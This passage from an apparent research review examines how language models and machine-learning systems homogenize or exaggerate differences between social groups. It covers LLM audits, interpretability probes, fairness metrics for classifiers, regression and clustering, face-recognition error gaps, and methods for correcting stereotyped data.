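| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.55 | 0.95 |

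GPT-5.1, which Zhong and colleagues accessed in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these studies. When given profiles, it placed 80.8% of people closer to their group's centroid than they really were, and its answers had only about half the normal spread within groups. But it also put the groups slightly closer together than they really are. In the geometric model, a pull of about 0.45 toward each group's own centroid would have much the same effect. So would sensible guessing by a model that knows only a few facts about each person, and these profiles named the person's continent but not their country. GPT-5.1's high homogenization rate is therefore weak evidence of stereotyping.

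Sensible guessing can't explain why Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ put groups 40% to 77% farther apart than the survey did. QwQ, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave answers that varied within groups about as much as people's did, so an audit of that variation alone would have ranked it best of the seven models. But it exaggerated the differences between groups more than any other model. Of the six attributes tested, education had the strongest effect on QwQ's homogenization.

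Larger models homogenized more than smaller ones from the same family. The rate rose from 28% to 55% between the two Llama models and from 69% to 83% between the two Qwen models, though two families are too few to establish a general effect of size. Lutz and colleagues also found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters portrayed groups less well than OLMo 2, which has 7 billion. The smaller Llama model's low homogenization rate may not be a good sign. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model mostly failed to use the profiles, because it matched people slightly less well with a profile than without one, and its rate depended on the real group labels for only one of the six attributes.

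All seven models had lower homogenization rates after a conversation than with a profile. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a short list of traits triggers a stereotype, while a conversation gives the model information about the individual. The accuracy figures only partly support this interpretation, because GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moved away from the group's centroid without getting closer to the individual. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's own answers was 0.54 after conversations about careers and 0.57 after conversations about investments, compared with 0.58 when it had no information about the person. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy also fell below its starting point.

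The two measures of centering also give conflicting results for GPT-5.1. After a conversation, it placed only 32.4% of people closer to the centroid, but on average its answers were closer to the centroid than people's were. This can happen if the model moves a minority of people a long way toward the center and most others a short way outward.

Because GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in these conversations, it could have introduced stereotypes. Zhong and colleagues therefore also used 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. In three of four models, answers based on a conversation were 11% to 16% farther from the group's centroid than answers based on a profile. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, showed no clear change. This test measured how far answers were from the group's centroid, not how accurate they were about the person, so it can't show that the models understood the users better.

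### Exaggerated party differences

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied Bordalo and colleagues' "kernel of truth" equation to six models from 2024 or earlier. They asked the models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on ten issues from the American National Election Survey, then compared the estimates with the positions Democrats and Republicans gave for themselves. The equation's measure of exaggeration, which Jeoung and colleagues write as γ instead of κ, is 0 if an observer sees the difference between two groups correctly.

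People's estimates gave an average γ of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Democrats really average 3.5 on a seven-point issue and Republicans average 4.5, an observer with a γ of 0.44 would place Republicans at about 4.9, and one with a γ of 1.66 would place them at about 6.2.

The size of the exaggeration varied so much that some models do not clearly differ from people. The standard deviation of γ was 1.16 for people and as high as 2.19 for the models. If these figures describe variation across the ten issues, only GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro are clearly above the human average. As in Bordalo and colleagues' data, part of the apparent exaggeration may reflect a real difference, since a party can take more extreme positions than its average supporter.

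Jeoung and colleagues also used a questionnaire about moral values that 919 people had answered. Five models had a positive average γ, from 0.02 for Llama 2 to 0.90 for Qwen2.5, which means that they exaggerated the differences on average. Llama 3 8B had a negative average (−0.33), which means that it understated the differences or shifted them in the wrong direction. There were no human estimates, so it isn't possible to tell whether people would have exaggerated less.

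Evidence about the cause is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether the models' estimates were less accurate on questions where some answers were especially representative of one party. On the election survey, the effect was in the expected direction for Democrats in all six models. For Republicans, it was in the opposite direction for Llama 2 and close to zero for GPT-4, and most of the averages were smaller than their standard deviations. The models may therefore exaggerate party differences without following Bordalo and colleagues' formula. They could, for example, have learned from political writing that already exaggerates those differences.

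### Differences invented for inkblots

Democrats and Republicans disagree about politics, so a model can exaggerate a real difference. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, wanted a subject on which groups have no established differences, so they used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art. In one task, 300 people looked at some of the images and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. In another, separate samples of 300 people predicted what members of two contrasting groups, such as men and women or introverts and extroverts, would name.

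GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2 model did both tasks. In the first, the researchers prompted a model to act as a member of a group and produce a list of words. In the second, they gave a model one of these lists and asked which of two groups it came from. If the model can't recognize a difference between the groups' lists, it should be right about half the time. The table shows how often Llama chose the right group.

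| Source of the words | Political party | Gender | Introvert or extrovert | City or country person | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, own associations | 46.0% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 49.0% | 50.8% |
| People, predictions about groups | 57.4% | 63.8% | 79.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, in a group member's role | 54.0% | 50.7% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, predictions about groups | 83.8% | 71.0% | 99.6% | 94.4% | 79.9% |

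People's own associations barely indicated which group they belonged to. When people predicted what each group would see, their predictions differed clearly between groups, and GPT-4o mini's differed even more. Zhao and colleagues call the models' behavior "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences had little to do with what either people or the models had named in the first task. They say that people, by contrast, moderately exaggerated weak but real tendencies.

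Two features of the design make that contrast less certain. Before the prediction task, both people and models read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups, which could have prompted them to invent some. People's own associations also showed so little group structure that they had almost nothing to exaggerate, so they may have invented differences too, only less extreme ones.

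The scoring method also favors stereotypes that language models recognize. Llama had not been trained on the participants' answers, so it had to guess the group from what it already associated with introverts or city people. If people's stereotypes differ from those of language models, the scores would understate how much people's predictions differed between groups. The results depended on which model did the guessing. For morning and night people, GPT-4o mini's predictions scored 8 points higher than people's when Llama guessed, but 19 points higher when GPT-4o mini guessed.

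Zhao and colleagues compared hundreds of people with one model given only a group label, which is open to objection. They therefore also showed GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers to three images and had it predict the answers to a fourth. The abstract calls this fine-tuning, but the researchers put the answers in the prompt and did not retrain the model. The predictions varied more than those based on a label, but less than people's answers. They differed little between groups, as did people's own associations. With this method, the model therefore homogenized people in general but did not exaggerate differences between groups.

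Models can also exaggerate by mentioning race too often. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,512 descriptions of fictional people by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2.5 with descriptions by human writers. The models emphasized racial markers more than the human writers did and used more culturally coded language. They described simplified lives in elaborate sentences. Because the descriptions often sounded positive, a test only for insults or negative traits would probably have missed the difference.

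### Evidence from inside the models

Tests of a model's output give only indirect evidence about the embeddings and other numbers inside it. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined these numbers in three small open models: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. When the input was a toxic statement about minorities, the probes identified which of four racial or ethnic groups it was about with roughly 75% accuracy.

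Each probe yields a direction in the model's feature space that represents a group. Hu and colleagues searched the last four layers for individual units, called neurons, that push the model's state in that direction. They listed the words each neuron makes more likely. Some lists named the group, while others contained places, surnames or historical terms. In Llama, for example, one neuron for Asian people made Chinese surnames more likely, and one for Black people did the same for "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "jazz". All three models had neurons that linked Native Americans with words such as "colonial".

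Hu and colleagues found similar associations when they used hospital notes, so they aren't just an effect of using toxic text. A neuron in Qwen linked Black patients with "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". The researchers kept only neurons whose words clearly related to the group, so the word lists show that these associations exist but not how much of a group's representation they make up. The probes also reflect the data used to train them. For White patients, indirect clues pointed strongly to Russia because Russian was the language the notes mentioned most often for them.

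Hu and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect what a model does. They gave the models notes that contained only indirect clues to a patient's race, such as a language or a country, and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made 36 errors in all, mostly by labeling White patients as Asian. Mistral made 21, usually by labeling White patients as Black.

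For patients affected by each model's most common racial misclassification, the researchers reversed the effect of the model's neurons tied to the wrong label and made it five times as strong. Qwen then gave the right answer for all of these patients, Llama for about 80% and Mistral for 75%. Reversing the effect of neurons tied to countries and languages helped less. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers were no longer usable.

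These corrections show that the neurons influence the answer, but they may not change how the model represents the patient. The neurons are close to the model's output and make words like "Asian" more likely, so reversing them could just stop the model from giving that answer. It would then often give the right answer because only two options remained.

The study also doesn't show whether the models represent members of a group as more alike than they are. A probe can separate two groups whether their members are tightly clustered or widely scattered, as long as the groups don't overlap much. To test for this effect, researchers would have to give a model equally detailed descriptions of many people from each group, then measure how much of the variation in those descriptions its internal representations preserve.

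## Effects on classification, regression and clustering

Suppose two groups are equally able, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a stereotype pulls one group's recorded scores halfway toward 0.5. A true score of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a true score of 0.1 becomes 0.3, so the stereotyped group's recorded scores run only from 0.25 to 0.75. Both groups still average 0.5, but an employer who accepts everyone with a recorded score of at least 0.8 would accept 20% of the comparison group and nobody in the stereotyped group. With a cutoff of 0.4, the employer would accept 60% of the comparison group and 70% of the stereotyped group.

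### Cutoffs and fairness measures

The pull toward 0.5 lowers every score above that value and raises every score below it. Comparing averages does not reveal this distortion because the total decrease equals the total increase. A cutoff separates the people these errors hurt from those they help.

In the table, a person is qualified if their true score reaches the cutoff. The comparison group's records are correct, so every qualified person in that group passes and no unqualified person does.

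| | Cutoff 0.8 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group who pass | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Pulled group who pass | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Qualified members of the pulled group who pass | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified members of the pulled group who pass | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Correct decisions about the pulled group | 80% | 100% | 90% |

An employer with a high cutoff therefore rejects the group's best members, while one with a low cutoff hires some people with true scores between 0.3 and 0.4. The same happens if the employer hires a fixed share of applicants instead. If the groups are the same size and the employer hires fewer than one in eight applicants, it will hire nobody from the pulled group.

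Three common fairness measures can reveal the problem. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) use all three to test language models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. Demographic parity compares the groups' pass rates, equalized odds compares their error rates among qualified and unqualified people, and accuracy parity compares their shares of correct decisions. At a cutoff of 0.8, the gaps are 20, 100 and 20 percentage points respectively. At 0.5, all three gaps are zero, although nearly every record in the pulled group is wrong.

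An auditor can avoid depending on one cutoff by checking calibration, which means comparing the true scores of people who have the same recorded score. At a recorded score of 0.7, the true score is 0.7 in the comparison group and 0.9 in the pulled group. The two groups' true scores match only at a recorded score of 0.5.

Calibration, equalized odds and accuracy parity all require knowing who was really qualified. If the employer's list of qualified people comes from the same distorted records, the system will appear to make no errors. Demographic parity requires only the decisions, so it would still show a gap, but that gap is evidence of distortion only if the groups are equally able.

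### Noise after the pull

An employer who knew the details of the pull could reverse it, or could simply use a cutoff of 0.65 for the pulled group in place of 0.8. Noise makes this remedy less effective. Suppose a group's true scores have a variance of 1, and clerical mistakes made after the pull add noise with a variance of 0.1. The pull shrinks the real differences but not the noise, so the reliability of the records (the share of their variation that reflects real differences) is

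reliability = (1 − α)² / ((1 − α)² + 0.1)

The records' reliability is 0.91 with no pull, 0.71 at α = 0.5 and 0.29 at α = 0.8. Reversing the pull at α = 0.8 stretches the real differences and the noise by the same factor, so the records regain their spread but their reliability stays at 0.29. No later calculation on these records can recover the lost information. If the noise had entered before the pull, the pull would have shrunk it too, and the reliability would have stayed at 0.91.

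The stereotype makes the group's records less reliable, so shrinkage leaves fewer of its members with high estimates, as happens with any test that is less reliable for one group. If the scores and the noise follow bell curves, and an employer accepts people whose estimated score is at least one standard deviation above average, about 15% of an undistorted group pass, compared with 12% of a group pulled at α = 0.5 and 3% of one pulled at α = 0.8.

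### Naive Bayes and a flattering stereotype

Abbasi and colleagues examined how stereotyping affects three standard methods, using artificial data so that they could control the distortion. One was naive Bayes, a method for sorting people into classes such as "interview" and "reject". For each class, it multiplies the share of past applicants in that class by how common each of the new applicant's features was within that class. It picks the class with the largest product. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within a class, the features are unrelated.

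Their example is the stereotype that Asian people are good at math. They argue that stereotyped data inflate how common math ability appears to be among the Asian applicants in each class. If the data inflate the figure by the same factor among interviewed and rejected applicants, the factor cancels out when the classifier compares the two products, so the inflation alone doesn't change any decision.

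Abbasi and colleagues showed a more direct effect in an experiment with 2,000 simulated people, half for training and half for testing. The data recorded whether each person was Asian, whether they were good at math, and one irrelevant random trait. People who were good at math were more likely to get an interview. The researchers then used the exponent formula of the representativeness model to exaggerate math ability among Asians, raising ρ from 1 to 10. As ρ rose, the classifier selected more Asian applicants, but its results for everyone else did not change.

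If 60% of Asian applicants and 40% of other applicants are good at math, then 77% of the Asian applicants have a good math record at ρ = 1, 88% at ρ = 2, and all but about 1 in 5,000 at ρ = 10. A classifier that selects everyone with a good math record will select those shares of Asian applicants. The other applicants lose nothing if the number of interviews is unlimited, as it was in the experiment. With a fixed number of interviews, each Asian applicant selected because of a false record would take another applicant's place.

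Naive Bayes can also add its own error by counting related evidence twice. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and past interviewers invited 80% of people with a good math record and 20% of people with a poor one, regardless of ethnicity. The correct estimate for anyone with a poor record is then 20%. But Asian applicants had good records more often, so more of them got interviews, and naive Bayes treats being Asian as further evidence in an applicant's favor. Trained on accurate records, it gives an Asian applicant with a poor math record a 24% chance of an interview and an applicant from the other group with the same record a 16% chance. At ρ = 2, the estimates are 32% and 12%, so the stereotype affects even people whose own records contradict it.

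### Linear regression and the source of the outcomes

Linear regression predicts a number, such as future sales, by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. Abbasi and colleagues analyzed mathematically how these coefficients change when one feature of one group is pulled toward an exemplar with strength α, while everyone's actual outcomes stay the same. They concluded that one part of the change is proportional to α and another part to α². However, the Woodbury matrix formula they print is missing an inverse. With the inverse restored, α also appears in a denominator, and the coefficients can rise and then fall as the pull gets stronger.

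The two groups from the opening example show this. Assume that the groups are the same size, that each person's outcome equals their true score, and that the employer fits a single line to everyone's recorded scores. The slope of the line is

slope = (2 − α) / (1 + (1 − α)²)

The correct slope is 1, but the fitted slope rises to 1.2 at α = 0.5, where the prediction is 1.2 times the recorded score minus 0.1. Someone in the pulled group with a true score of 0.9 has a recorded score of 0.7 and a predicted score of 0.74, which is still too low but closer to the true score. Someone in the comparison group with the same true score has a correct recorded score but a predicted score of 0.98. The regression introduces errors into the comparison group's scores by partly correcting the pulled group's.

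At α = 1 the slope returns to 1, because the pulled group's records are all identical and no longer affect it. Everyone in that group gets a prediction of 0.5. An auditor who checked only the slope would find nothing wrong, even though the stereotype has erased every difference within the group.

In their regression experiment, Abbasi and colleagues gave each person a privileged or unprivileged status and three features between 0 and 1. The outcome was twice the third feature minus the second, plus a little noise. They chose the person with the lowest outcome as the exemplar, moved the unprivileged group's features toward that person's, and recalculated the outcomes from the distorted features. The coefficients hardly changed, but the unprivileged group's predicted outcomes fell steadily as α, the strength of the shift, rose. The average outcome in such data is about 0.5 and the lowest is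 about −1, so an α of 0.5 lowers the group's average to about −0.25.

The kind of harm depends on whether the stereotype distorts the outcomes as well as the features. A sales figure does not depend on what someone believed about the employee. The mathematical analysis fits this case, and an auditor can find the harm by comparing predictions with sales. If the outcome is a rating from a supervisor who shares the stereotype, the experiment fits better. The regression then predicts the ratings accurately, so checking its errors will not reveal the harm, even though the whole group gets lower ratings than it deserves.

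Holding the outcomes fixed would also have removed the average gap in the experiment if the regression had a constant term and group membership among its features, because such a regression always predicts each group's average correctly on its training data. Individual members would still get wrong predictions, especially those who differ most from the exemplar.

### Clusters that sort people by group

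K-means divides people into k clusters without using any outcomes. It starts with k centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between people and their centers. A shop might use it to decide which customers should get the same offers.

Moving a few points can change an entire clustering, so Abbasi and colleagues ran an experiment instead of deriving a formula. People formed two clouds, one around (0, 0) and the other around (1, 1), and each cloud contained half of each group. The researchers pulled the unprivileged group toward an arbitrary exemplar and measured the results with the Rand index and balance. The Rand index is the share of pairs of people that two clusterings both put together or both keep apart. Balance measures how evenly the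 groups mix in the least mixed cluster. Both measures fell as α rose, but the effect was strong only at larger values of α.

A simple case, with the exemplar at (1, 1) and each cloud treated as a single point, suggests why a weak pull has little effect on the clusters. When α is below about 0.54, the best two clusters are still the original clouds. Above that value, the unprivileged people from the lower cloud have moved far enough to join the upper cluster. One cluster then contains only privileged people, and the other is two-thirds unprivileged. The new clusters agree with the original ones on about 63% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random assignment. People from the lower cloud, who had the same features, end up in different clusters depending on their group.

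The clustering cost can also be misleading. Abbasi and colleagues expected it to rise if the exemplar is an outlier, but with the exemplar at (1, 1) and α = 0.8, it falls by about 40% because the group pulled toward the exemplar is more compact. This drop results from lost differences between people, although analysts usually take a lower cost as a sign of better clusters.

In the same study, a method that forces each cluster to contain a mix of groups had a higher clustering error than ordinary k-means on stereotyped data. In the simple case, keeping the original, balanced clusters at α = 0.8 would more than double the error. With accurate data, the ordinary clusters are already balanced, so requiring balance adds almost no error. Someone who saw only the distorted data might conclude that fairness greatly increases the error, when most of the increase comes from the distortion.

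In all three experiments, the researchers distorted the data according to their own models. The results show how a pull or an exaggeration would affect these methods, but not how often either occurs in real data.

### Occupations in biographies

In a well-known early test on real data, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019, *Bias in Bios*) collected online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text with the occupation removed. The classifiers were less often correct for women than for men in mostly male occupations, and the reverse tended to hold in mostly female ones. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but did not close them, so the remaining words still carried information about gender.

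Such gaps can make an occupation look even more uniform than it is. Suppose women are 20% of surgeons, and a recruiter's software recognizes 75% of the men and 60% of the women as surgeons. Women will then be only about 17% of the surgeons the recruiter sees. If developers train the next version of the software on those surgeons, women's share may fall again.

The test on biographies shows one way a classifier can fail a group's atypical members. If it identifies surgeons by their resemblance to the typical surgeon, it will overlook those who resemble him least. The test does not show that the classifiers' embeddings pulled women toward a stereotype. A classifier trained on few female surgeons may recognize them poorly just because it had few examples, and women and men in the same occupation may also describe different kinds of work.

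### Face recognition

A face recognition system turns each photograph into an embedding and reports a match when the similarity between two embeddings reaches a threshold. The threshold is normally the same for everyone, so if the embeddings of different people in one group lie unusually close together, the system will more often mistake one member of that group for another.

A modest loss of spread can greatly increase false matches. In the opening example, two random members of the comparison group have records within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time, compared with 36% in the pulled group. If a system compared people on ten unrelated scores like this one and required all ten to be that close, the pulled group would have about 600 times as many false matches. Real face embeddings are more complicated, but they also have many coordinates.

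The gaps in real systems can be similarly large. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025 by the US standards agency NIST, gives figures for an algorithm whose threshold should produce one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall. When NIST compared different people of the same sex, age range and country of birth, the rate was about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. All the photographs were high-quality portraits, so poor lighting or angles cannot explain the difference.

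Small error rates matter more when the system searches a large collection of faces. NIST gives the example of a collection of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with an algorithm that confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If the person in the search photograph is not in the collection, the system still returns a match about 18% of the time for a woman and 0.8% for a man.

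NIST also ran searches on a collection of about 350,000 people. One algorithm returned false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of this gap arose because the collection contained more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a mistake. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that region in the collection reduces the ratio to about 60. The gap was much smaller for another algorithm, with no group's rate more than three times that of East European women.

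These gaps need not come from stereotypes. NIST's companion page, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and says that differences between groups can arise when a group is underrepresented in an algorithm's training images. An algorithm trained on few West African faces may not have learned which features distinguish them. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have the usual higher false match rates for East Asian faces, which supports this explanation. The embeddings of the affected groups are probably tightly packed, but this is an inference, because NIST measures similarity scores rather than embeddings.

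Depending on how people use the system, a false match could let a stowaway board a plane or lead a shop to eject an innocent customer. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial surveillance, after its system generated thousands of false matches.

### Does bias in a model predict bias in its tasks?

A face-recognition system compares embeddings directly, but most systems use them as input to another task, such as scoring loan applications. In 2022 Ryan Steed and colleagues used the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that biases from a model's original training reappear in such tasks. Correcting one widely used model could make many systems fairer if the hypothesis is true, but otherwise bias in an embedding may be a poor predictor of who gets a loan.

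Researchers have disagreed for years about whether bias in a model's representations carries over to its results on a task. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematical proof that fairer representations lead to fairer results, but also several experiments that found little connection. In one of the largest, from 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between bias in the representations and bias in the results. Another study from that year found that bias did carry over. Some researchers attribute the conflicting findings to measurement, since most studies used one measure of bias for the model and a different one for the task.

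Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for both. They gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and tested which occupation the model matched to the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often a model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. The models first continued the text, then answered a multiple-choice question, sometimes preceded by examples. In four open models, the occupations' scores in the two formats had a correlation of at least 0.94. Similar tests with other questions gave correlations of at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

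This is strong evidence that changing the prompt leaves a model's pattern of gender associations largely intact. It is weaker evidence about embeddings, because both measurements used the model's output on the same sentences. The correlation can also be high even when the size of the bias changes. In the larger Llama 3 model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked the multiple-choice question without examples, although the same occupations remained the most biased.

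Ramos and colleagues studied a bigger change, in which developers attach an image model to a language model and train the combination to answer questions about pictures or write captions. They used ten versions of CLIP, the model that matches images with text, which were about equally capable but differed in bias. None of the 28 correlations they calculated between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished systems was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, but with only ten models, even a correlation of that size can easily be due to chance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

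The proposed explanation is that the extra training made the models more alike. Average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means that two models arrange a set of images identically. This would explain why a CLIP model's original bias did not predict the final bias, but it does not show that the finished systems were fair, because they could all have ended up with much the same bias.

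The CLIP scores also depended on which pictures the researchers used. Of 29 models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on a task that involves one kind of picture.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent language models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In one task, the models divided 100 points among schools and universities of different status for a person with a given surname. In another, they scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' qualifications stayed the same and only the names changed.

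Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher in status than common surnames, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated them 54 points higher. Yet the surname changed these two models' average scores for applicants by less than a tenth of a point. In five of the eight models, an equivalence test showed that the effect on decisions was practically zero. Llama 4 Maverick slightly favored elite surnames, and the results for the other two models were too uncertain to interpret.

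Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The near-zero effects in the models with the strongest associations are better evidence that a model can encode a stereotype without its decisions reflecting it. The effects may have been small because each application contained four relevant pieces of evidence about the applicant. As with shrinkage, group membership should matter more when there is little evidence about the individual.

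Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the occupations that a model stereotypes most in one setting are also the ones it stereotypes most in another, while Ramos and colleagues tested whether a more biased model produces a more biased system. The first can be true without the second if all the models have learned similar stereotypes and later training changes how strongly those stereotypes affect their outputs. None of the studies measured how much variation the models represent among a group's members, so they provide little evidence about the effects of homogenization.

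A more direct test is to change the model's associations and see whether its decisions change. Arzaghi and colleagues retrained three small language models to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. The researchers then used each model, before and after retraining, to predict credit risk, employment and income from real records.

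One version of the test kept the language model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. Fairness between women and men improved in 24 of 27 comparisons. Another version trained the language model itself to make the predictions, and fairness improved in 23 of 27. The exceptions were mostly in the credit data, the smallest of the three sets, where Llama's gap in favorable predictions grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. These results are the best evidence that associations in a model affect its later decisions. But the retraining adjusted all of the model's parameters, so it may have changed more than the associations with gender.

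Most of the improvements were also much smaller than the change in the associations. When the researchers trained Llama to predict who earned more than $50,000, the gap between women and men in predicted high incomes fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. A larger share of men than women in those records earned more than $50,000, and a classifier trained on the records can learn that difference regardless of what the language model associated with women beforehand.

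## Ways of undoing the distortion

An employer whose records distort a group can try to correct the records, change the model that learns from them, or change how people use the model. Correcting the records requires estimating the pull strength α and the exemplar, because the records include neither. An employer who knew both, along with the group's members, could reverse the geometric pull exactly.

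### Estimating the exemplar and the pull

Abbasi and colleagues start from the group's centroid. The pull moves it a fraction α of the way toward the exemplar, so the original centroid, the shifted centroid and the exemplar lie on a straight line in that order, and

α = (distance from original centroid to shifted centroid) / (distance from original centroid to exemplar)

The records show where the shifted centroid is. They also include the exemplar, who doesn't move, although nothing marks this person out from the other members. The original centroid is unknown, and this is where Abbasi and colleagues need the equal-groups assumption. They assume that the original centroid was within a distance ε of the comparison group's centroid, which they take to be undistorted. Their procedure has three steps:

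1. Find every member who could be the exemplar. A member qualifies if a straight line from them through the shifted centroid, extended beyond it, passes within ε of the comparison group's centroid.
2. For each candidate, calculate the smallest possible α, which puts the original centroid at the point where the line first comes within ε.
3. Choose the candidate with the smallest α.

The result is the weakest stereotyping that could explain the records. The last step favors distant candidates, because a more distant exemplar can move the centroid just as far with a weaker pull.

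In the employer example, a pull of 0.5 toward the applicant at (90, 40) moved the four applicants' centroid from (75, 60) to (82.5, 50). The comparison group's centroid is (65, 60), so the true gap was 10 points. The table shows the procedure's results for different values of ε.

| ε | Estimated α (true value 0.50) | Corrected centroid | Corrected spread (true value 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | No member qualifies | – | – |
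| 8 | 0.60 | (71.4, 64.8) | 22 |
| 10 | 0.50 | (75, 60) | 18 |
| 12 | 0.43 | (76.8, 57.6) | 16 |
| 15 | 0.32 | (79.0, 54.6) | 13 |

Whenever the procedure finds an exemplar, it finds the right one, but it gets α right only when ε equals the true gap. If ε is above about 20, the shifted centroid itself counts as close enough to the comparison group's, and the procedure detects no stereotyping. The correction therefore works only if the employer already knows how different the groups really are.

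### What the spread adds

A pull toward a group's own centroid doesn't move the centroid, so this procedure would miss it even at α = 0.9. The group's spread would reveal it. If the two groups were equally varied to begin with, then

α = 1 − (group's standard deviation / comparison group's standard deviation)

A ratio of 0.6 implies that α is 0.4. For the four applicants, the ratio is 0.5, which gives the correct α of 0.5 and requires no choice of ε.

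The employer can then treat each member in turn as the exemplar and work out where the original centroid would have been. If the applicant at (90, 40) is the exemplar, the centroid would have been at (75, 60), 10 points from the comparison group's centroid. The other three members give points between 21 and 32 away. Choosing the closest result identifies the right exemplar and restores all four records, including the real 10-point difference between the groups. Abbasi and colleagues don't use the spread this way. This method requires the groups to have been equally varied, but not to have had the same average.

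Comparing features one at a time also helps find a pull that affects only some of them. If only the test scores were pulled, their standard deviation would be half the comparison group's, while the interview scores would have the normal spread.

The estimate from the spread still assumes that the two groups are equally varied, and Guinote and colleagues' finding that powerful groups behaved more variably is a reason to doubt that. If the group's true standard deviation was already 0.8 times the comparison group's, a recorded ratio of 0.6 means that α is 0.25, rather than the 0.4 that equal variety would imply. Noise that enters after the pull makes the estimate of α too low. With a true variance of 1 in both groups and a noise variance of 0.1, a pull of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.44. An employer who gets very different values of α from the centroid and the spread knows that at least one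 assumption is wrong, but not which one.

### Recovering the shares of traits

The representativeness model needs a different correction because the distortion it describes changes the share of a group that has each trait. Let λ′ be a trait's representativeness in the distorted data. Abbasi and colleagues' equation implies that λ′ raised to the power 1/(1 + ρ) is proportional to the trait's original representativeness. Multiplying this number by the trait's share in the comparison group, then scaling the results for all traits to add up to 1, recovers the group's true shares.

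Their printed procedure instead uses the power 1/ρ and leaves out the comparison group's shares. This matters in the commuter example, where those shares are 50% walking, 40% driving and 10% cycling. At ρ = 2, the values of λ′ are 0.68, 0.29 and 5.45. The correct calculation takes their cube roots, which are 0.88, 0.66 and 1.76, and multiplies them by the comparison group's shares. This gives 0.44, 0.26 and 0.18, which scale up to exactly the true shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

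| | Walk | Drive | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Distorted shares (ρ = 2) | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Power 1/(1 + ρ), with comparison shares | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Power 1/ρ, with comparison shares | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Power 1/(1 + ρ), without comparison shares | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Printed procedure | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The printed procedure makes the exaggeration of cycling worse, mostly because it leaves out the comparison group. Even if the two groups were identical and nobody had distorted anything, it would estimate that a third of the group used each way of getting to work. The omission may be a mistake in writing up the steps, since the comparison group's shares appear in the surrounding text.

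Someone also has to estimate ρ. Abbasi and colleagues assume that the logarithm of every trait's true representativeness was between −ε and ε, and take the smallest ρ that fits:

ρ = (ln λ′ − ε) / 2ε, for the trait with the largest λ′

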